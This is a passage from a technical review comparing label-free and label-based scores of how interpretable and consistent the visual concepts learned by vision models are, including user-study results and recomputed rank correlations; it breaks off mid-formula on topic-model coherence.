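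Alshami and colleagues applied CPE to their five bottleneck models and got the reverse of their VPS results. All the models appeared highly polysemantic, and CFM and MSAE were among the worst. The researchers considered this implausible because example images and earlier user studies suggested that the concepts were mostly clear. In their own user study, both scores correlated positively with people's judgements, but VPS correlated more strongly.

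They give two reasons for CPE's results. First, CPE needs a cut-off to turn each attribution map into a visible region, and the vision-language model may react to the chosen cut-off or to the unnatural look of a masked image. Second, words and appearance group things differently. The word "wheel" covers both a bicycle wheel and a ship's steering wheel, so a concept that responds to both could seem to have a single meaning. The same wire mesh might be a "fence" in a photograph of a garden and a "net" in a photograph of a football pitch, so one appearance could count as two meanings. Merging synonyms does not help, because a fence and a net are different things. The padding may also explain the high scores, since Alshami and colleagues kept it.

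Vision-language models may also neglect visual detail in favour of things they can name, as *VLMs Need Words*, a 2026 study, argues. After its researchers taught models arbitrary names for shapes, such as "Mary" or "anchor", the models' internal features carried more accurate information about the shapes. A model could therefore describe a concept for an unusual curve vaguely or inconsistently even if every region looked the same.

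### Asking for a name, and testing it

Several papers from 2026 use multimodal models to name concepts without additional training. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, the model LLaVA receives a concept's highlighted images together and briefly describes what the highlighted regions share, though it can also answer that there is no visual concept. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* uses separate prompts to describe the highlighted region of a single image and to summarise the concept.

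The order of these steps matters when a concept has two meanings. A model asked what eight wheels and seven clocks have in common might reasonably answer "round objects", which would hide the two meanings. Describing each one separately before summarizing would produce "wheel" eight times and "clock" seven times. The individual descriptions are therefore worth keeping when testing for a single meaning.

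Known regions also make it possible to check how often a concept gets the wrong name. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing how reliably multimodal models label regions when the masks are given. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) also uses given masks, to compare two ways of naming concepts. The vocabulary has 51 names, 11 for broad kinds of object and 40 for parts. A method that takes the highlighted region into account identified parts better than CLIP-Dissect, which ignores location and more often named the whole object. Because the masks were exact, the difference must come from the naming method, not the quality of the concepts.

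Without masks, one can test a name by its consequences. *CoSy* (Kopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's proposed name to an image generator, passes the generated pictures through the network and checks whether the neuron responds to them more strongly than to ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026), which uses CoSy to evaluate its own explanations of neurons, describes the score as

(mean activation on generated images − mean activation on control images) / standard deviation on control images

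If a neuron has a mean activation of 8 on generated images of wheels and 2 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 2, the name "wheel" scores 3. A low score is harder to interpret, because the name may be wrong or the generated images may depict the concept badly.

CoSy tests whether a name fits a neuron, but not whether the name covers everything the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds equally to wheels and clocks could score 3 for both "wheel" and "clock", and a researcher who tried only "wheel" would miss the second meaning. Clustering the regions first and naming each cluster separately would supply both candidate names. If the generated images for two unrelated names then both activate the neuron strongly, that is evidence for two meanings that does not rest only on the similarity of the original regions.

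## Do scores with and without labels agree?

If a label-free score usually agreed with scores based on human labels, researchers could rely on it where no labels exist. Checking this requires both kinds of score for the same models. Alshami and colleagues published both for bottleneck models trained on human concepts, and Wittenmayer and colleagues published both for CFM, several of its variants and some competing models.

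### How much labelling does each score need?

Not every score falls neatly on one side:

| Human labels needed | Scores |
|---|---|
| Where each part is, as points or masks | Part-consistency, stability, EPG, and the locality, consistency and impurity scores used for CFM |
| Which concepts each image contains | Semantic coherence for models trained on human concepts |
| No concept or part labels | C²-score, semantic coherence for discovered concepts, monosemanticity score, VPS, CPE |

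Semantic coherence appears twice because, for models trained on human concepts, it uses only images labeled as containing the concept. If a "wheel" concept also responds to clocks, its score does not drop, because photographs of clocks without wheels are left out. A fully label-free version would use the images in which the model detects a wheel, so the clocks would lower the score.

The labels can also make a concept look worse than it is. CUB's concept labels describe whole species, so the comparison includes photographs in which the relevant part is hidden. If a leaf covers a bird's head, a map for "blue crown" has nothing correct to highlight, and whatever it highlights will probably lower the average similarity. Coherence for these models is therefore only partly label-free, so its agreement with EPG is weaker evidence for label-free scoring than it may seem.

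### Why coherence can be moderate when EPG is low

Alshami and colleagues tested six bottleneck models on CUB, PartImageNet and the Pascal-Part photographs that contain a single annotated object. All six were built on ResNet-50 and trained three times each. Three are "hard" models (AR-CBM, SCBM-A and SCBM-G), which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final classifier, while the three "soft" models (CBM, CEM and MCBM) pass on richer values.

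The attribution maps came from Grad-CAM. It weights each feature map of a late layer by its influence on the concept, adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the photograph. The table shows averages over the six models. The last column gives the estimated score of a map spread evenly over the photograph, based on the average mask size in the training images.

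| Dataset | Semantic coherence | EPG | EPG of an evenly spread map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.50 | 0.34 | about 0.12 |
| PartImageNet | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.36 | 0.065 | 0.05 |

In their text, Alshami and colleagues put EPG at around 40 percent for the hard models on CUB, 16 percent on PartImageNet and 5 percent on Pascal-Part. From CUB to Pascal-Part, EPG falls by about four fifths but coherence by only about a quarter. Most of the models predicted at least 95 percent of concept labels correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed their weak localisation.

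Alshami and colleagues conclude that the maps are repeatable but too broad or in the wrong place. Coherence stays high because the highlighted regions resemble one another, but EPG is low because most of the attribution lies outside the part.

This reading is plausible, but part of the drop in EPG comes from the masks. CUB marks individual parts only with points, and the masks used there appear to outline the whole bird. If so, a "beak" concept that highlights the entire bird would get a perfect EPG on CUB and a very low one on a dataset with beak masks. EPG would then measure different things on CUB and Pascal-Part, so the drop would not necessarily mean that the models are worse at finding parts.

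Comparing each EPG with the EPG of an evenly spread map removes some of this effect. The models score about 2.7 times as high as such a map on CUB, twice as high on PartImageNet and only 1.2 times as high on Pascal-Part. Their maps on Pascal-Part are therefore barely more concentrated on the named parts than a map that does not depend on the photograph.

Even this comparison may be too harsh, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 2 percent of the image. For 46 of Pascal-Part's 89 concepts, the average mask is smaller than one cell. A left eyebrow, for example, covers 0.09 percent of the image on average. Even if a map put all its weight on the one cell containing the eyebrow, its EPG would be about 0.04.

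Coherence would hardly drop in this case, because the cell would contain the eyebrow, the eye and some forehead in every photograph, and the pooled features would therefore be similar. Pascal-Part also has separate labels for left and right eyes. A concept that highlights both eyes instead of just the left one would lose about half its EPG, but its regions would still look alike.

Moderate coherence with low EPG therefore has at least two possible explanations. The maps may be in the wrong place, or in the right place but too coarse. Checking whether each map's peak lies on or near the named part would help distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues use a similar check in their part-consistency score, but they check for whichever part the box contains most often rather than the named part.

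Coherence may have dropped because the photographs in PartImageNet and Pascal-Part are more varied than those in CUB. Coherence also fell on those two datasets for models that discover their own concepts, which supports this explanation because those concepts don't have to match the labelled parts.

### Do coherence and EPG rank the models alike?

The two scales differ, so rankings within a dataset test agreement better than the size of the drop does. The table gives the published averages, with EPG based on Grad-CAM.

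| Model | CUB: EPG | CUB: coherence | PartImageNet: EPG | PartImageNet: coherence | Pascal-Part: EPG | Pascal-Part: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.280 | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.42 | 0.064 | 0.36 |
| CEM | 0.403 | 0.51 | 0.145 | 0.45 | 0.066 | 0.37 |
| MCBM | 0.260 | 0.46 | 0.174 | 0.45 | 0.056 | 0.34 |
| AR-CBM | 0.376 | 0.49 | 0.164 | 0.45 | 0.074 | 0.40 |
| SCBM-A | 0.371 | 0.52 | 0.135 | 0.44 | 0.067 | 0.36 |
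| SCBM-G | 0.344 | 0.51 | 0.141 | 0.44 | 0.062 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation between EPG and coherence is 0.46 on CUB, 0.93 on PartImageNet and 0.90 on Pascal-Part. These correlations, and those below without a named source, were calculated for this report from published averages. On Pascal-Part, AR-CBM ranks first and MCBM last on both scores. On CUB, MCBM is also last on both, but AR-CBM is second on EPG and fifth on coherence.

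With only six models, unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.46 by chance nearly one time in five, and 0.9 or more less than one time in a hundred. Several coherence scores are tied when rounded to two decimal places. Depending on the unrounded scores, the correlation could be from 0.37 to 0.54 on CUB, from 0.71 to 1 on PartImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.94 on Pascal-Part.

Variation between training runs is a bigger problem. On PartImageNet, five of the six models have a coherence of 0.44 or 0.45, while the spread between runs reaches 0.03 for one of them. The sixth, CBM, scores 0.42 with a spread of 0.05. Another set of training runs could easily produce a different ranking.

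Pooling the datasets would make the agreement look much stronger than it is. The rank correlation across all 18 combinations of model and dataset is 0.97, but this mostly reflects differences between datasets. Under both scores, every model scores higher on CUB than any model does on PartImageNet, and every model scores higher on PartImageNet than any model does on Pascal-Part. This pattern alone would produce an average correlation of about 0.89 even if the models were ordered randomly within each dataset.

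### The attribution method matters as much as the labels

Both scores also depend on the same Grad-CAM maps. A model whose maps scatter at random would tend to score poorly on both, so some agreement could come from the maps rather than the concepts. Alshami and colleagues recomputed EPG with two other attribution methods, which makes it possible to test this.

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the rate at which the concept score changes with that pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer, pixel-level map. On CUB, the average EPG over the six models varies considerably by method, from 0.27 with Input×Gradient to 0.34 with Grad-CAM and 0.64 with Guided Grad-CAM.

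It also changes the order of the models. Alshami and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of EPG with itself for each pair of attribution methods:

| Attribution methods compared | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.37 |
| Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.26 |
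| Mean | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On both CUB and Pascal-Part, MCBM has the lowest EPG of the six models with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and the highest or joint highest with Input×Gradient. Only the attribution method changes, while the masks, models and formula stay the same, so a labelled score is not a fixed standard for judging a label-free one.

The means in the last row hide a clear pattern. The two methods that share the Grad-CAM map agree fairly well, and most of the disagreement involves Input×Gradient. The same pattern appears when one compares coherence, still computed from Grad-CAM maps, with each version of EPG:

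| Dataset | Coherence and Grad-CAM EPG | Coherence and Guided Grad-CAM EPG | Coherence and Input×Gradient EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| PartImageNet | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.23 |

Coherence thus agrees closely with EPG when both use some form of Grad-CAM, and loosely or not at all when EPG uses Input×Gradient. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the shared maps, but Input×Gradient may also simply produce poor maps. On Pascal-Part, its average EPG of 0.053 is no better than that of an evenly spread map, so its ranking of the models may be mostly noise. Computing coherence from Input×Gradient maps as well would help distinguish these explanations. If coherence then followed the Input×Gradient version of EPG, the two scores would agree whenever they use the same maps, even poor ones.

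A labelled test that needs no attribution maps gives little support to either score. The SUB benchmark uses generated bird pictures in which one typical attribute of a species is replaced with another. It tests separately whether a model detects the new attribute and whether it no longer reports the old one. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, below the 50 percent expected from random answers. Alshami and colleagues see this as a sign that the models memorise which attributes go with which species.

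This detection rate has a rank correlation of 0.12 with coherence and 0.31 with Grad-CAM EPG on CUB, both well within the range of chance. MCBM's rate also varied by 18 percentage points between runs, enough to move it from first place to last. SUB tests whether a model recognises an attribute in an unfamiliar combination, so it need not agree with scores that measure where the maps fall. Still, a model can have fairly coherent maps for an attribute and miss that attribute when it appears on the wrong species.

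Coherence also depends only weakly on how much weight the concept labels get in training. Alshami and colleagues reduced this weight step by step to a thousandth of its usual value. Coherence changed little, except in the hard models on CUB, which scored best at higher weights. Coherence may therefore be a poor measure of how well a concept matches its name.

### Does CFM do equally well with and without labels?

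The labelled scores that Wittenmayer and colleagues used for CFM also work for concepts that a model discovers by itself, but EPG does not.

CFM's locality is 44.3 percent on PartImageNet and 44.5 percent on COCO-Stuff, and its consistency is 15.3 and 13.1 percent. Some concept usually overlaps a labelled part fairly well, but which concept does so often changes from one image to the next. CFM still did better than every competing model on locality, consistency and impurity.

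The competitors include MSAE, DN-CBM and SALF-CBM, which Alshami and colleagues later scored on MS COCO without labels. The next table combines the two papers' results.

| Score | Part masks needed? | CFM against MSAE | CFM against DN-CBM | CFM against SALF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, consistency and impurity | yes | better | better | better |
| C²-score | no | about equal | better | better |
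| Semantic coherence | no | worse | better | better |
| VPS | no | better | better | better |

The scores in the table all rank CFM above DN-CBM and SALF-CBM. They disagree about MSAE, which is clearly behind CFM on the labelled scores, level with it on the C²-score and ahead of it on coherence. CPE, which also needs no part labels, contradicts most of the table by ranking both CFM and MSAE among the worst models.

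The maps could explain the disagreement over MSAE. CFM finds concepts patch by patch, so each concept comes with a map. MSAE describes the image as a whole, so its maps require a separate method that traces a concept's activation back to the pixels. If these maps are scattered, the region containing 90 percent of the activation will be much larger than the labelled part, and its overlap with the mask will be low. The C²-score and coherence average the features under the map, so weight that spills over the edge lowers them less. MSAE's concepts could then respond to image content about as consistently as CFM's, even though their maps locate that content less precisely.

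CFM has no lead over MSAE on the C²-score, even though its DINO-based smoothing might have been expected to give it one.

### Nine variants of one model

Wittenmayer and colleagues trained nine versions of CFM on ImageNet with different settings. These allow a cleaner comparison because all nine use the same CLIP backbone and produce their maps in the same way. The table shows five of them, with the labelled scores from PartImageNet. Lower is better for impurity, and higher is better for the other scores.

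| Version | Locality, in percent | Consistency, in percent | Impurity | C²-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 concepts per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.338 | 0.561 |
| 6 concepts per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.355 | 0.570 |
| 128 concepts per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Without smoothing | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.219 | 0.442 |
| Older type of autoencoder | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.688 | 0.315 |

The older type of autoencoder penalises total activation instead of limiting the number of active concepts. Its locality is better than the standard version's, but its consistency is only 2.8 percent. Some concept fits almost any part in any image well, but hardly any concept fits the same part from image to image. This autoencoder also has by far the lowest C²-score, so the C²-score agrees with the labelled consistency score and not with locality.

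Across all nine versions, the C²-score has the following rank correlations with the labelled scores. The sign for impurity is reversed, so a positive value always means that the scores agree about which version is better.

| Labelled score | PartImageNet | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Impurity | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Locality | −0.42 | −0.55 |

All three of these scores use the same masks, but only the consistency score requires a concept to fit the same part across many images. The C²-score also compares what a concept highlights in different images. Whether scores compare a concept across images seems to matter more for their agreement than whether they use labels.

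Removing the smoothing step concentrated each concept's activation more within single labels, so impurity improved from 0.338 to 0.219. But consistency and the C²-score both fell, which suggests that the concepts became purer within each image and less reliable across images.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a label-free score can substitute for a labelled one, but it has clear limits. Two of the nine versions do much worse than the rest on both scores, which raises the correlation. Without them, it falls to 0.71 on PartImageNet and 0.74 on COCO-Stuff, and the remaining C²-scores all lie between 0.543 and 0.570. Wittenmayer and colleagues also trained a version on SigLIP-2, a larger and newer backbone. Adding it to the original nine gives correlations of 0.71 and 0.80, so the two scores may agree less when comparing different networks than when comparing variants of one.

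The two scores can also diverge when the dictionary grows. In the test with about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 concepts, labelled consistency barely changed, but the C²-score fell from 0.488 to 0.465 to 0.418. This is probably because the larger dictionary still contains the good concepts that determine the labelled score, but also many mediocre ones that lower the average C²-score. The ceiling on the C²-score for rare concepts may add to the fall, since each concept in a larger dictionary may be active in fewer images.

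### The missing comparison

Across the nine versions, the two scores' averages for whole models agree, but this does not show whether the scores agree about individual concepts. Because the labelled average reflects only the best-matching concepts, the C²-score could agree with it about whole dictionaries and still be wrong about many of the concepts people see in explanations.

A direct test would compute both the C²-score and Huang and colleagues' part-consistency score for the same concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their score with part labels only by showing examples of concepts that the labels miss, and neither Alshami and colleagues nor Wittenmayer and colleagues ran the direct test. Jonas Fischer and Bernt Schiele co-authored all three papers, so a comparison by a different group would be especially useful.

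The materials for such a test already exist. A ProtoPNet trained on CUB has 2,000 prototypes, and every test photograph has part points. For each prototype, one could record the hit rate, which is how often its box contains its most frequent part, and compute the consistency of its highlighted regions from the same maps. The correlation would then be computed over 2,000 prototypes instead of six or nine models. Using the hit rate itself would be better than using the pass mark of 0.8, which treats rates of 0.79 and 0.10 alike.

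To test whether the scores agree, both would have to use the same photographs. Under the published rules, part-consistency covers all roughly 30 test photographs of a species, while the C²-score would select the ten with the strongest responses. A prototype that responds to the head in those ten but to varying parts in the other 20 would score well on the C²-score and badly on part-consistency, even if the two methods agreed about every photograph.

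Species differ in how alike their photographs are, so the score would also need to subtract a separate random baseline for each species. Otherwise, prototypes of uniform-looking birds would rank too high. Huang and colleagues' two cuckoo prototypes would be a good first test because one stays on the head while the other changes location, and a useful label-free score should separate them clearly.

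FaCT's concepts would be harder to test because many species share them, while the part-consistency score is defined for a single class. One could instead count hits over all the photographs in which a concept is active. Concepts for branches or water would need separate treatment because they would fail any test based on bird parts, however consistent they are. For concepts that mostly highlight the bird, the comparison would show how often a score based on visual similarity disagrees with one based on shared body parts.

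## Which scores match human judgement?

When a score based on appearance and one based on labelled parts disagree about a concept, both can be compared with human judgement. Human judgement also matters because people read the explanations. But researchers have asked people different questions, and a score that predicts the answers to one question may not predict the answers to another.

Most of the results are rank correlations, which are easier to understand as the share of concept pairs that a score and a group of people put in the same order. If the underlying values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.7 means they agree on about 75 percent of pairs, 0.5 means about 67 percent, and 0.2 means about 57 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent. For comparison, the monosemanticity score agreed with people on 79 percent of pairs.

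### The C²-score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran their user study mainly to test whether people prefer FaCT's concepts to the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. They randomly chose 200 concepts from a DenseNet-121 version of FaCT and 60 channels from the original network, taking half of each from an early layer and half from a late one. For each concept or channel, they showed the ten images that activated it most strongly, with attribution maps. They also prepared a second version of each FaCT concept without the maps, which brought the total to 460 questions. They divided these among ten groups of volunteers. Each of the 38 volunteers answered 46 questions, so about four people saw each question.

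The participants rated each row of images from 1 to 5 for "how interpretable and consistent" they found the concept. Because the question combines two properties, some people would give a low rating to a pattern that is consistent across the images but hard to make sense of. The labels on the scale mention only interpretability, and the paper calls the results interpretability scores.

People found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels, which agrees with the C²-score. For each participant, the researchers also correlated the marks given to individual late-layer concepts with those concepts' C²-scores. The correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20.

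Chance is very unlikely to explain 38 positive correlations. Participants in the same group saw the same concepts, so their results are not independent. But even if we count each group as a single coin toss, ten positive results in a row would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

The size of the correlations is harder to interpret, because the paper does not specify whether the ranking included the channels as well as FaCT's concepts. If it did, and nearly all channels are worse than nearly all concepts, a score could correlate well with people's marks just by separating the two groups.

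We can work out how large this effect could be. Suppose a participant sees *a* concepts and *b* channels, *n* in total. Both the participant and the score rank every channel below every concept, but their rankings are otherwise unrelated. The average ranks of the two groups differ by *n*/2, which contributes *ab*/4 to the variance of the ranks. The total variance of the ranks is (*n*² − 1)/12. The expected correlation is the ratio of the two:

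ρ = 3*ab* / (*n*² − 1)

An average participant saw ten late-layer concepts and three late-layer channels with maps, which gives 90/168 = 0.54. A score that couldn't rank FaCT's concepts at all would therefore still show a moderate correlation. In this extreme case, about 30 of the 38 participants would have correlations above 0.4 through group separation and luck, so the reported 33 would be little evidence that the score can rank FaCT's concepts.

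The number of strong correlations is better evidence. Under the same assumptions, only five or six participants would exceed 0.7, but 20 did in the study. An overall correlation of 0.7 would require a correlation of about 0.36 between the score and the participant's marks among FaCT's concepts alone. The C²-score therefore probably tracks people's marks within FaCT, though perhaps less closely than the published figures suggest. Repeating the calculation without the channels would settle whether it does.

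The comparison tests only the pairwise similarity part of the C²-score. Subtracting the same random baseline from every concept does not change their order, so the correlations would be identical without it. They support using pairwise similarity to rank concepts in a shared dictionary, but do not show whether subtracting the baseline treats class-specific and shared concepts fairly.

It also covers only late layers. People marked early-layer concepts too, but the researchers did not report how those marks correlate with the score. Early-layer concepts are often simple patterns, such as curves, that appear on many kinds of object. A vision model that is good at recognising objects might compare such patterns less reliably.

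The attribution maps seem to matter most for these early concepts. Among concepts that people had marked 2.5 or lower without maps, the maps raised the marks, by about half a point on average in the early layer. A concept for upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points and one for backgrounds gained 3.0. Part of this gain may be a statistical artefact, because with about four people per question, some concepts will get an unusually low mark by chance, and a second group will tend to mark them higher with or without maps. Selecting concepts by their marks with maps and checking for the reverse effect would show how large the artefact is.

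### Scores for multiple meanings

Alshami and colleagues asked people more directly whether a concept has several meanings. They divided 45 participants and 60 concepts into three groups. If the groups were similar in size, about 15 people judged each concept. An example question shows five highlighted regions and a choice of answers.

The researchers first checked whether the participants agreed with one another, using Krippendorff's alpha:

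α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference. Alpha is 0.7 if this average is 0.6 for two people's ratings of the same concept and 2.0 for two ratings drawn from the whole study. The study's alpha was 0.698. By a common convention, values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support tentative conclusions.

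That convention applies to single ratings, and averages are much more reliable. By a standard formula, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α), which is 0.97 for 15 people. If the researchers compared the scores with average ratings, disagreement among participants can explain almost none of the gap between a score's correlation and 1.

VPS, which looks for separate visual clusters, had a rank correlation of 0.513 with people's judgements. CPE, which measures how varied the verbal descriptions are, had a correlation of 0.175. These correlations mean that VPS matches people's judgement about which of two concepts has more meanings roughly 68 percent of the time, and CPE roughly 56 percent.

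The p-values printed with these correlations are puzzling. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this large if the two rankings were unrelated. For a fixed number of concepts, a larger correlation must have a smaller p-value, but the paper gives 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE:

| Score | Correlation | Printed p-value | p-value for 60 concepts | Sample size that fits the printed value |
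|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPS | 0.513 | 0.023 | about 0.00003 | about 20 |
| CPE | 0.175 | 0.002 | about 0.18 | about 300 |

The two printed values therefore cannot both come from the same 60 concepts, even if they were swapped. Perhaps the VPS test used the 20 concepts of one group and the CPE test used individual ratings, since 15 people judging 20 concepts would produce 300 ratings. A printing error is also possible.

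The strength of the evidence depends on how many concepts the correlations cover. If both cover all 60, the evidence is strong for VPS but too weak to rule out chance for CPE. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.68 for VPS and from about −0.08 to 0.41 for CPE. With only 20 concepts, the interval for VPS would widen to between 0.09 and 0.78. Alshami and colleagues call the association with VPS "numerically stronger" but say that their p-values do not establish a significant difference between the two scores. Testing the difference would also require the correlation between VPS and CPE, because both scores describe the same concepts.

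People's judgements are also limited by how many images they see. VPS clusters a concept's 15 strongest images, while the example question showed five. Suppose three of the 15 images show clocks and the other 12 show wheels. If the five were chosen at random, there would be a 26 percent chance that none showed a clock. Everyone who saw that question would reasonably answer that the concept has one meaning, and VPS would appear to be wrong for finding a second.

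The comparison did not include semantic coherence, so the study supports using DINOv2 features to look for clusters but doesn't show that the average similarity used in the same paper matches human judgement. The C²-score's higher figure (0.7, against 0.513 for VPS) also doesn't show that it is the better score. The 0.7 describes correlations with individual people and may be inflated by the inclusion of channels, while the 0.513 appears to describe a group. The questions and concepts also differed.

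### Do people agree with part labels?

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements with scores based on part labels. Its method builds concepts from DINOv2 features and assigns exactly one concept to each image location. The study compared this method with CFM and with PIP-Net, the prototype network whose purity measure uses the images closest to each prototype.

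The researchers recruited 120 people through an online platform. Each person answered 21 questions about consistency and 21 about location, with seven concepts from each method in each set. For the consistency questions, people saw the image patches that activated a concept most strongly and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the patches all showed the same visual feature. Among the questions in the three user studies, this one comes closest to what consistency scores are supposed to measure.

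In the second kind of task, people saw the same sort of patches next to a new image with four marked regions. They had to choose the region that matched the concept, or answer "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model located the concept. This task tests whether people understand a concept well enough to predict what it will highlight in a new image.

Overall, people rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent than those of either competitor. The table compares the location task with several labelled scores, all in percentages. PIP-Net's scores are from its first training stage, which uses no class labels.

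| Dataset and measure | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, purity | 54.5 | 37.3 | 16.1 |
| CUB, correct answers by people | 65.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| PartImageNet, labelled consistency | 16.3 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| PartImageNet, locality | 36.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| PartImageNet, correct answers by people | 69.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 |
| Stanford Cars, correct answers by people | 72.9 | 63.6 | 56.7 |

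On CUB, the three methods rank in the same order by purity and by people's answers, but the gaps between them differ greatly. DisParQ scores 17 points higher than PIP-Net on purity, but people located the two methods' concepts about equally well.

On PartImageNet, DisParQ ranks first on both labelled consistency and the human test, but the order of the other two methods differs. CFM has higher labelled consistency than PIP-Net, while people located PIP-Net's concepts more often than CFM's. This mismatch remains if PIP-Net is scored after it has also learned to classify, because its labelled consistency then drops to 6.4.

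Locality does rank the three methods in the same order as people do, which seems reasonable because locality and the human judgements both concern where a concept falls in a single image. But the match depends on how many concepts are kept per image. Pardyl and colleagues kept only CFM's 16 strongest. With 64, CFM's locality rises to 38.8, above both other methods. And with only three methods, a random ordering would match people's one time in six.

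The two human tasks also give partly different results. On PartImageNet, people rated the concepts of all three methods as similarly inconsistent, but DisParQ was 16 points ahead of PIP-Net on the location task. On CUB, DisParQ had a clear advantage in the ratings but almost none in the location task. A concept can look inconsistent in a row of examples and still be easy to find in a new image, perhaps because the other three regions are obviously wrong.

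The choice of regions may also favour DisParQ. The wrong answers were other regions that the same model had identified. DisParQ's regions cannot overlap, while several of CFM's concepts can be active in the same place. If two marked regions show nearly the same part of a car, people may choose the wrong one even though they understand the concept.

The small number of concepts also limits these results. Across the three versions of the survey, people rated only 21 concepts per method for consistency, seven from each dataset. Because the significance tests treat participants as the random sample, they show that another 120 people would probably give similar answers about the same concepts, but not that other concepts from the same models would produce the same result. If the location task also used about seven concepts per dataset, replacing one could change a method's result by up to 14 points,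 while PIP-Net and CFM differ by less than five points on PartImageNet.

Pardyl and colleagues did not compare people's answers with a C²-score, semantic coherence or VPS, so their study cannot show whether labelled or label-free scores match human judgement better. Testing that would require people to judge the same concepts that both kinds of score had rated. All three user studies also come from papers that introduced the score or model they tested.

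### Scores that imitate people

Some researchers have tried to predict people's answers directly. The Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, imitates a psychological experiment in which people see images that strongly activate a unit of a network and images that activate it weakly. They then see two new images and choose the one that belongs with the strong examples. The more often they choose correctly, the more interpretable the unit.

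The score uses a vision model trained on human judgements of similarity in place of a person. It compares each new image with both sets of examples and turns the result into a probability of choosing correctly. This probability correlated well with existing human results, and a further experiment with people supported its predictions. Because the score can be computed without new participants, the researchers could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. They found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

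A unit can have a high score even if it has more than one meaning. Suppose the strong examples show wheels and clocks in equal numbers, while the weak examples show landscapes. A new picture of a clock resembles half of the strong examples and none of the weak ones, so a person or a program will match it correctly. The experiment tests whether the examples help someone predict a unit's response, and people can often do this for a unit with two clear meanings.

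The PASTA-score learns from ratings of explanations instead. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators for *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. The explanations came from 20 methods and covered 1,000 images. Five annotators rated each explanation on each of six questions, including whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand, and how much it changed when the image was altered.

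To predict these ratings, the researchers pass an explanation through a vision-language model. They enter a heat map as an image overlaid on the photograph, and the output of a concept bottleneck model as a sentence listing its concepts. A small network then turns the vision-language model's features into a predicted rating from 1 to 5. The researchers train this network on the most common of the five human ratings and test it on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data.

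The predictions worked best for the questions about whether an explanation was consistent with how the person would explain the class and whether they could trust it. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute this to more varied ratings and better agreement among annotators on these questions. The predictions were worse for questions about ease of understanding and about changes to the image.

In the first of these questions, "consistent" instead describes how well one explanation matches a person's own reasoning about one image. A concept could highlight beaks in one photograph and tails in the next and still seem reasonable each time, because both help people recognise a bird. The PASTA-score would not detect this change, since it never compares a concept's regions across images. Annotators also generally preferred heat maps to concept-based explanations, so a low score for a bottleneck model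 may partly reflect the format rather than the quality of its concepts.

Language models can also take the place of users. *ConSim* (Poché et al., 2025) gives a language model concept-based explanations of a classifier and tests how well it can then predict the classifier's outputs for given inputs. If the explanations improve its predictions, they convey something useful about the classifier. This tests both the concepts and how they are communicated, while a consistency score evaluates only the concepts.

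Poché and colleagues found that different language models ranked the explanation methods consistently. That is useful for repeating an evaluation, but the models could agree with one another and still differ from people. For example, a language model can process a long list of concepts without getting tired, and it may have already learned which concepts usually go with a class. The experiments used text classifiers, so they do not show whether the approach works for highlighted image regions.

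The Machine Interpretability Score and the PASTA-score fall between labelled and label-free scores. They need no new labels to rate a concept or an explanation, but both depend on human judgements collected earlier. Their predictions are most trustworthy for explanations that resemble the ones people judged.

### When an automatic score stops tracking people

Research on topic models shows how a score can lose its connection to human judgement. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of texts, such as "court, judge, trial, jury". As with visual concepts, nobody labels the topics in advance, so researchers need another way to tell whether a topic is coherent. A common choice is to average a measure of association over all pairs of a topic's main words. If *p*(*x*) is the share of text passages that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) the share that contain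 both words, the association is

NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / (−ln *p*(*x*, *y*))

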